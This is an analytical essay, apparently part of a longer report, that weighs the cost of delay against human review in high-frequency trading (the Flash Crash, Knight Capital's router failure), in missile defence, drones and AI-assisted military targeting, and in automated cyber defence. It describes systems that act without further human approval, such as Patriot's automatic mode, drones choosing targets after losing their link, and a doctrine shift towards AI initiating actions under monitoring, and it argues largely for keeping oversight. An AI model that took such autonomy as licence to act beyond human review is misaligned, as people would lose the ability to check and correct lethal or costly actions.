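Most trading records leave out orders that fail, so researchers could see who won a race but not who else had taken part. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those about failed orders. Britain's financial regulator had required the exchange to hand it over. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading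 days in the autumn of 2015.

They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second participant to have been reacting to the first. They set this limit by measuring how quickly the fastest traders responded to a message from the exchange. The table compares these traders' response times with that of a person, who needs about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal.

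| Event | Duration in microseconds (millionths of a second) | How many fit into a person's reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Most common winning margin in a race | 5 to 10 | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| Fastest trader's response to the exchange | 29 | 8,600 |
| Median winning margin | 46 | 5,400 |
| Average winning margin | 79 | 3,200 |
| A person's response to a simple signal | about 250,000 | 1 |

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The races in one company's shares lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. Traders taking the stale offer won about nine races in ten, and market makers who cancelled in time won the rest.

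The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. That is little for a household, but the same estimate implies that ending the races would cut the cost of trading, as usually measured, by 17%. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This figure is less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London to every stock market. Budish, who co-wrote both this study and the earlier one, argues for a reform that these numbers support, but the race counts are hard to dispute because they are based on the exchange's own time stamps.

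The break-even rule assumes that the loss from delay grows with every hour. In a race, the full loss occurs within a fraction of a millisecond, so a firm that took half a second to approve its order would lose the same £2 as a firm that took an hour. Even if the stale price stayed available during the review, two minutes of review by someone earning £60 an hour would cost £2.

Nearly all of this cost comes from being slower than rival firms. Someone buying shares for retirement loses nothing if the price on exchange B is corrected a few microseconds later, and if every firm slowed down equally, they would share the same profits. But this applies only to the last few microseconds of speed, not to automation as a whole. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from human to electronic trading made investing cheaper, so slowing the race is a different aim from returning to human trading.

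### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported on the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited version of their summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

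Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing investments. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and with no time limit. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

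High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, then began to resell them, as they normally do within minutes. Their trading raised the total volume, much of which now came from traders who did not want to keep the contracts. The fund's program sold faster when volume rose.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
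| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then starts to recover |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program finishes while prices are rising |
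| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

A second crisis hit individual shares as the futures recovered. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move so that people could assess the situation. Those people had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and others left the market. Those that went back to manual trading could handle only some of the shares they usually traded, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

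With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder offers that market makers had never expected anyone to use. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

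High-frequency traders' part in the crash is still disputed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual E-mini trades. By their 2014 revision, they had concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting ahead of slower traders when everyone wanted to trade at once. In the version published later, they stress that the high-frequency traders' behaviour did not change as prices fell. These traders' ordinary strategy was therefore enough to add to the fall, without any fault in their programs.

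The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* anticipated that defenders of high-frequency traders could point out that the program at the centre of the crash did not belong to those traders. Defenders could also argue that fast traders sped the recovery by buying again and by carrying the rebound in futures over to shares. The regulators' account only partly supports the second defence, because some high-frequency firms kept trading shares as the indices recovered but others cut back or stopped.

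The cost of delay explains the high-frequency traders' use of automation better than the fund's. A market maker without automation would have lost money all day, but the fund had managed its earlier sale over several hours. Waiting in a falling market carried some risk, but far less than a high-frequency trader faced from being slower than its rivals. The fund could have set a minimum price, or had a person check progress every few minutes, with little loss. The 9% rule was a form of advance approval, and it failed because the people who set it had not allowed for volume that came from traders passing the same contracts around.

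### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled orders for small investors. Its automated router split each customer order into smaller orders for the market. Knight changed the router's software before the New York Stock Exchange introduced a new programme for small investors. As Feldman explains in the legal case brief *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no second technician checked.

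The old code on that server once had a feature that stopped it from sending more orders when the customer's order had been filled. Knight had since moved the feature elsewhere and never retested the old code. Orders for the new programme triggered the old code, and the router did not detect that they had already been filled.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router was handling just 212 customer orders. In the 45 minutes before Knight stopped it, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt. If the loss built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million.

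No one could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but a person could easily have checked the servers before the market opened. At $200 for an hour of a second technician's time, the check would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of such a loss by more than about one in 2.3 million. It would not have delayed any trades, and at worst Knight would have joined the new programme late.

Knight also had a strong financial reason to be careful, because the risk it failed to control was mostly its own. The $12 million penalty was under 3% of what it lost in the market. Some companies review too little because the harm falls on others, but that explains little of this case.

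### Circuit breakers and risk limits

A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically after a large price move. During the CME's five-second pause in the Flash Crash, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Because the pause applied to everyone trading the E-mini, no one lost a trade in that contract to a faster rival by stopping to think. For those five seconds, delay had no competitive cost, only an absolute cost to people who urgently needed to trade.

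Five seconds gives programs and traders who already want to buy plenty of time to act, though it is too short for a person to investigate anything. The E-mini reached its low for the day just as the pause began, and the regulators found that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause. One recovery is not enough to establish how much the pause contributed, since prices might have turned anyway, but the timing makes it the best evidence that a pause can work.

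The firms' own pauses were less helpful. Each firm reduced its own risk by stopping, but when many stopped at once, almost nobody was left to buy. Investors who still had sell orders in the market bore most of the cost. A pause for human review can therefore harm others when only some participants take it.

In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500, and in September it extended them to more shares and funds. If a price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes across all US markets. The regulators also considered price bands, which block only trades outside a set range. US exchanges began replacing the single-share breakers with them in 2013. Bands reduce the absolute cost of stopping, because traders who accept a price within the range don't have to wait.

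Exchanges can also limit the damage by cancelling bad trades afterwards, an option that doesn't exist after a mistaken missile launch. But if a trader buys at a very low price and sells something else to offset the risk, the exchange may cancel only the purchase, leaving the trader exposed on the sale. Several firms gave this uncertainty as a reason for holding back during the crash, so the SEC had the exchanges set clearer cancellation rules.

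Pre-trade risk limits are applied to each order before it reaches the market. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Such checks might have stopped Knight's router almost at once, since its orders far exceeded what its customers had asked for.

People set the limits beforehand and a computer applies them, so the delay per order is tiny, but even tiny delays matter in a race. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of races, a message that arrived second won because of small random differences in the exchange's own processing. A firm with slower safety checks than its rivals would lose trades, so each firm has a reason to make its checks as light as possible. A rule that binds every broker reduces that pressure.

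The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010, two years before Knight's failure, but the rule did not prevent it. The SEC's (2013) case against Knight was its first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. With such a control, nobody at Knight would have needed to find the faulty server before stopping the losses.

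### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If all messages are delayed equally, they arrive in the same order as before and the race continues. To protect a market maker, the exchange must delay orders that take an offer but not messages that cancel one, or update certain offers itself while the incoming orders wait. The first method can let a market maker easily win a race it would otherwise lose by 10 microseconds. It may also let the market maker withdraw offers that investors were relying on.

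Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019. The SEC approved one from IEX, a US stock exchange that delays orders by 350 microseconds and adjusts some prices during the delay. It rejected Cboe EDGA's proposal to delay only the orders that take offers.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, in which exchanges would stop processing orders one at a time and hold frequent batch auctions instead. In each auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the trades it can at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at £10.00. If it failed, the other firms would have to bid against each other for the shares, pushing the price up towards £10.02. Traders would be "forced to compete on price instead of speed", according to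 the proposal as quoted by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

With auctions every tenth of a second, an advantage of 10 microseconds would help only if news came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, when only the fastest firm could respond in time. That is one ten-thousandth of the time. Firms would have much less reason to pay for a faster cable and would rarely lose by slowing down a little.

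Exchanges already use similar auctions to open the trading day, so the method is practical. But as of early 2019, all 13 US stock exchanges processed orders continuously for the rest of the day. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the fast firms, and others who earn money from the race, have a strong incentive to keep the present system. They predict that batch auctions would make trading 17% cheaper. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also predicted that markets with batch auctions would have more orders available at each moment and so would probably have fewer small flash crashes, which is plausible.

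Even if batch auctions ended the race, people would not go back to approving trades. An auction every tenth of a second would leave less than half of a person's reaction time, and with longer intervals there would still be too many orders to check. The London data contain about 51 million messages a day. Traders sent at most half of them, because each order or cancellation produces at least one reply. If traders sent 25 million and a person spent 30 seconds checking each, the work would take about 25,000 people the whole trading day. Ending the race would allow time for better automatic checks, but the cost of labour would still rule out human approval of every order.

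### Narrow programs and limits set in advance

High-frequency trading shows that competition can remove people from individual decisions completely, but not that delay favours AI systems with broad goals. A program that reacts to a price in 29 microseconds has time only for a simple rule, and it cannot make long-term plans or look for new ways to earn money. People choose the strategy, decide what the program may trade and set its limits while the market is closed, when a day's delay matters little. Under McCluskey's test, these programs would not be a cause for alarm, because the firms did not have to give them broader goals to compete.

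Narrow programs can still cause damage that nobody intended. The fund's program followed its 9% rule exactly, and high-frequency traders as a group held no more than about three or four thousand contracts, as usual. That practice limited their own losses but meant they soon had to sell what they had bought. Each firm could test its own program beforehand, but none could test how all the programs would behave together when most of the other buyers had left.

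AI agents built on language models are too slow for these races, because producing a single word takes them far longer than a race lasts. They are more likely to choose investments, write trading software or adjust the limits of the fast programs. Investors and engineers now spend minutes or days on such decisions, so a few microseconds make no difference. A firm could not use the speed of the races to justify ending its review of this work. Ending the review would also remove the stage at which a second technician could have prevented Knight's $460 million loss.

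## Missile defence, drones and military targeting

Armed forces, like trading firms, can lose if they act after their opponents. In missile defence, a missile may arrive before a person can decide whether to intercept it. In drone warfare, jamming can cut the radio link an operator needs to control the drone. In targeting, a person still approves each strike, but AI systems propose targets so quickly that there may be little time to examine each one.

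### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies it by speed, height, path and whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator must order the launch. In automatic mode, which exists mainly for ballistic missiles, the computer launches at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

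Suppose a radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. It will arrive in 67 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If ten missiles arrive together, a crew that approves each launch in turn has less than seven seconds for each. Requiring approval for every launch would let some missiles through. The cost of delay is mostly absolute, because the missile takes the same time to arrive however long the attacker took to decide to launch it.

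### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks. On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The aircraft had not answered the request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

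The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had poor contact with the headquarters that could have helped them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

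A person approved this launch, but the approval added little because the crew had almost no information except the computer's classification. The same minute of review would have been more useful with a good link to headquarters.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a further order. When the computer gave a false warning of a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without a further order.

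In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles in the war with Iraq and had probably hit all of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, or more than 4,000 for each missile. The task force found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. It recommended giving operators more control.

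Errors are hard to avoid with so many friendly flights. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The actual number of false alarms would be lower, since many flights never came near a battery. But a system that classifies almost every aircraft correctly can still endanger its own side when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

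### Drones that lose their operators

An operator usually steers a small attack drone using live video from its camera. A jammer can drown out the video or the control signal, most often near the target, where the drone flies low and the defenders keep their jammers. The operator's decision can then no longer reach the drone, even though it may take only a second to make.

Ukrainian developers have found several ways for a drone to continue its mission when it loses satellite navigation or the link to its operator. With target lock, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone keeps following it and steers into it if the link fails. Other software compares the ground below with stored images so the drone can find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Some drones can also recognise types of target, such as aircraft or tanks, and choose among them.

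Ukraine combined these methods in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could then adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact.

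Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence claims that the V2U, a Russian drone that searches for targets before diving on them, can choose and attack a target without an operator. The claim comes from a wartime opponent and concerns what the drone can do, which may differ from how Russia uses it. There is similar uncertainty about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 United Nations report linked to attacks in Libya without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts took this as evidence of full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes that.

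Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) gives the best-known performance figures, estimating that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, a unit would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. The comparison was uncontrolled, so drones with better software may also have had better crews or easier targets. Even half that gain would be enough to explain why armies want the software.

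The gain is still possible if a person picks the target before the link fails, because Bondar's figures concern drones that can fly the last part of the route without a link. Russia and Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot block. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the operator in control until impact.

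Drones now cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure includes drones that people fly by hand, so although it shows how much armies depend on drones, it is weak evidence of how many drones choose their own targets.

The risk to civilians depends on how long a drone flies after the last human decision. If a drone loses its link ten seconds before impact, someone could still walk up to the target, but little else can change. If it searches an area for half an hour, the scene may change completely. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm to attack a group of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval covers a search for each one.

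### AI targeting in the Iran war

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, AI helped find targets, but people made the final decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted satellite images, intercepted signals and other data to flag possible targets for commanders. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, queues possible targets for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff had previously done this work by moving information among eight or nine systems.

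Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A single team reviewing every attack would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had 29 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The rate of attack therefore does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets, and there are no good public figures on the number of reviewers or the time they took.

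Software that spares staff from moving data by hand can give them more time to check each target, or it can let them approve more targets. Commanders choose how to use the saved time, and a commander who wants to stay ahead of the enemy will be tempted to use all of it for more strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That can be true even if the people deciding have too little time to question the software's recommendations.

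On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on this problem. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tornado case supports this warning, since the crew approved the launch but had no independent way to check the target. The public information about Iran so far supports it less clearly.

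### The Minab school strike

Much of the argument about Iran concerns a US strike that hit a girls' elementary school in Minab in February 2026. In March, the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), the newspaper found that the strike was a targeting mistake during an attack on the neighbouring Iranian base, which had once included the school building. NOTUS adds that outdated data reportedly made the school appear to be a military facility.

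The number of deaths remains uncertain. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as reporting that at least 168 children were killed, and Common Dreams reports that at least 175 people were killed, most of them children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

It is not publicly known whether AI played any part. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Without answers, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the software made the error, passed on an error from an old database, or had nothing to do with it.

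If old data caused the strike, lack of time on the day cannot fully explain it. Buildings don't move, so someone could have compared the target list with recent images weeks earlier, though a hurried reviewer would have been less likely to do so. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope more AI could prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. The comparison would take seconds, and only the flagged targets would need more of a person's time.

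### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

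The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

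Pentagon policy requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces receive it. This review happens long before any battle, so it doesn't slow an operator's response to an attack. The policy exempts some weapons from review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Under the exemption, these systems may target objects such as missiles, but not people. The policy therefore already allows automatic defence where approval would take too long.

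A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The text is less strict, and allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review and supervised ones that defend a base. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. US diplomats said in 2016 that they had left "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI sets a similar standard, "context-appropriate human involvement".

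The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets. It also excludes cyber capabilities, even though they too can act faster than people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of a weapon system. Otherwise, a tool that recommends a thousand targets a day could avoid a review that a new drone would have to pass.

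### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. It also requires systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. It does not tell the Pentagon to end human approval of strikes.

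A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions about the revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weakening safeguards or hurrying reviews could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would expel US forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says he wanted answers by 26 June. The Pentagon had not yet published a new text, so Gallego was objecting to what it might do.

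A draft Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, but NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, write some of the directive's testing rules into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Another provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That provision was only in the Senate committee's version.

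The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has revised the directive, including its requirements for human judgement or testing. Oliverio, writing nearly two weeks after the deadline, still treated the 2023 version as current. The Pentagon may have revised the directive quietly, as it has done with related rules before.

The military quietly changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new version describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. That would put the human on the loop. The doctrine says the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require" fully autonomous systems, but cautions against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It does not itself authorise such weapons.

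### How often seconds matter

The military argument for dropping human approval is that the side that observes, decides and acts first can destroy the other before it responds. If one army waits for approval and its enemy does not, the slower army may lose soldiers, or the war. This is a competitive delay cost, with far higher stakes than in trading. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a January 2026 speech in which Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

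The argument depends on how often a decision has to be made within seconds. There is no good public count, but rough times for common decisions give some idea.

| Decision | Time available | Effect of a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a ballistic missile | About a minute | The missile usually gets through |
| Guide a jammed drone to its target | Seconds | Impossible without a link, but a person can choose the target earlier |
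| Intercept a propeller drone first seen 50 km away | About 17 minutes at 180 km/h | Small for one drone, large for hundreds |
| Attack a vehicle that may drive away | Minutes to hours | Sometimes the vehicle escapes |
| Attack a building | Usually days | None in most cases |

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft dropped or fired about 29,000 bombs and missiles, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. By this count, interceptions were about three in every 10,000 uses of force. Some of the air strikes were urgent, particularly those supporting troops under fire, but they usually allowed minutes for a decision. Interceptions make up a larger share in Ukraine, where Russia launched more than 800 drones in one night in September 2025. Even there, many drones are slow enough that a person has time to consider any one of them, and the main difficulty is finding enough people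 to consider them all.

As with the cancer cure, removing approval saves little time when the other steps take much longer. If an army needs 20 minutes to find and hit a vehicle, and approval takes one of them, removing approval saves 5% of the time. If better software cuts the other steps to four minutes, the saving rises to 20%. But weapons still need time to fly. A cruise missile travelling at 880 kilometres an hour takes 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, and a person could review the target during the flight if the missile can change course.

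The case for acting without approval is therefore strong for missile defence and for the last seconds of a jammed drone's flight, and it may become strong where drones fight other drones. Although these decisions are a small share of the total, an army that got them wrong could lose a war. But these cases do not justify removing people from decisions about attacking buildings or about what a drone should look for.

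Much of the delay that Hegseth complains about is administrative. In the same speech, he criticised committees that take "months and years", far longer than any operator's decision. On 28 September 2026, he signed a memo to speed up the delivery of weapons against drones. In the original version, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon and set a ten-day target for legal reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That version also barred the services from repeating safety reviews unless something important had changed. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, as Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

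The Pentagon stressed that the memo did not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons. Cutting duplicate paperwork can therefore bring a weapon into service months sooner without taking a person out of any decision in battle, but hurrying the tests is riskier.

### Friendly fire and hurried testing

Patriot had been in service for nearly two decades by 2003, so haste in building it did not cause the accidents. The army had prepared it for heavy missile attacks and then used it among many friendly aircraft. Realistic testing could have shown that its criteria for classifying something as a missile were broad and that it identified friendly aircraft poorly. A shorter test programme would cover fewer conditions, and unusual combinations, such as a failed identification device and a missing communications link, would probably be among the first cut.

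Evidence about current testing is limited. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The division that helps projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten cannot represent all 300, but the figures suggest that the Pentagon has assigned few people to check its AI projects.

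Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons. There is more reason to trust it to prevent friendly fire than to prevent harm to civilians. An army that shoots down its own aircraft loses the crew, just as Knight Capital lost its own money, so it has a strong reason to test its weapons. In Minab, Iranian families lost relatives, and those deaths affect the US military only through law, politics, conscience and damage to its alliances. Horowitz still wanted Congress to pass a law protecting the role of human judgement.

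### Accidental escalation between automated forces

Even well-tested weapons can behave dangerously when they respond to one another. Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones, and each side's drones are programmed to destroy 1.5 times as many enemy drones as their own side has just lost. A fault destroys one drone. The other side loses 1.5 on average in reply, then the first side loses 2.25, and so on. If each reply takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes after five minutes and destroys about 58 drones, bringing the total to 171, even though both sides' drones have followed their instructions.

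If people on the side that lost the first drone took five minutes to decide how to respond, no more drones would be lost in that time, and they could ask whether the loss was an accident. It could also help to set a rule in advance that each reply destroys half as many drones as the last, because the total would then never exceed two. Real forces do not follow such neat ratios, but a fight grows in the same way whenever each side automatically answers with more force than it received.

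Some evidence for this danger comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a game in which people played governments with many autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game cannot show how likely this is in a real crisis, and there is no well-documented case of two automated forces starting a war by accident.

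Unmanned weapons could also make a crisis easier to contain, because losing one kills nobody. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, and the United States prepared to strike Iranian targets. President Trump said he called off the attack ten minutes before it was due, after learning that it might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The lack of a crew made restraint easier, but so did the time between the loss and the response, which an automatic order to retaliate would have removed.

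A pause is harder to arrange between armies than between traders. In the Flash Crash, one exchange could stop everyone at once, but hostile forces obey no common authority. An army that pauses alone may be attacked. Agreements to keep people in charge would also be hard to verify. According to Just Security, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius drones are capable of more autonomy than their operators have allowed. Inspecting the hardware would therefore not reveal how an army planned to use it.

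Each side can still limit what its own systems do without approval. A defensive system that fires only at objects approaching a base can make terrible mistakes, as Patriot did, but it does not pursue the attacker or choose new targets across a border. If a person had to approve any attack beyond the defended area, the system could still respond quickly to missiles, and people would have time to find out whether the first shot was an accident.

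## Automated response to cyber attacks

Many defences against cyber attacks are easy to undo. For example, a security team can reconnect a laptop that it disconnected by mistake. Letting software act before a person has checked is therefore less risky than in missile defence, where nobody can call back an interceptor. Waiting for the check can also allow more damage, since attackers often move within minutes.

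The damage a delay causes depends on two intervals. The first is the time between a software flaw becoming public and attackers using it, when a defender has to install a fix. The second is the time between attackers breaking into one computer and reaching others, when the defender has to stop them.

### From a flaw's disclosure to its first use

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that human review can be "a structural disadvantage" against opponents whose software does not wait for approval. Much of its evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* says Sergej Epp, head of security at the software company Sysdig, created the tracker. The essay reports that the average time from a software vulnerability's disclosure to its first use fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026,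 and is projected to reach one minute by 2028.

The tracker covers only flaws with a confirmed attack, about 1.5% of published flaws. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains that the tracker counts the days from a flaw's publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the earliest sign of its use in any of three catalogues, two of attacks and one of attack code. The last column of the table shows the longest delay the data could have contained on 11 May 2026, the date of the tracker's latest audit.

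| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median days to first use | Average days | Used by the day of publication | Longest possible delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 3,052 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 1,956 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 1,226 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 495 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 130 |

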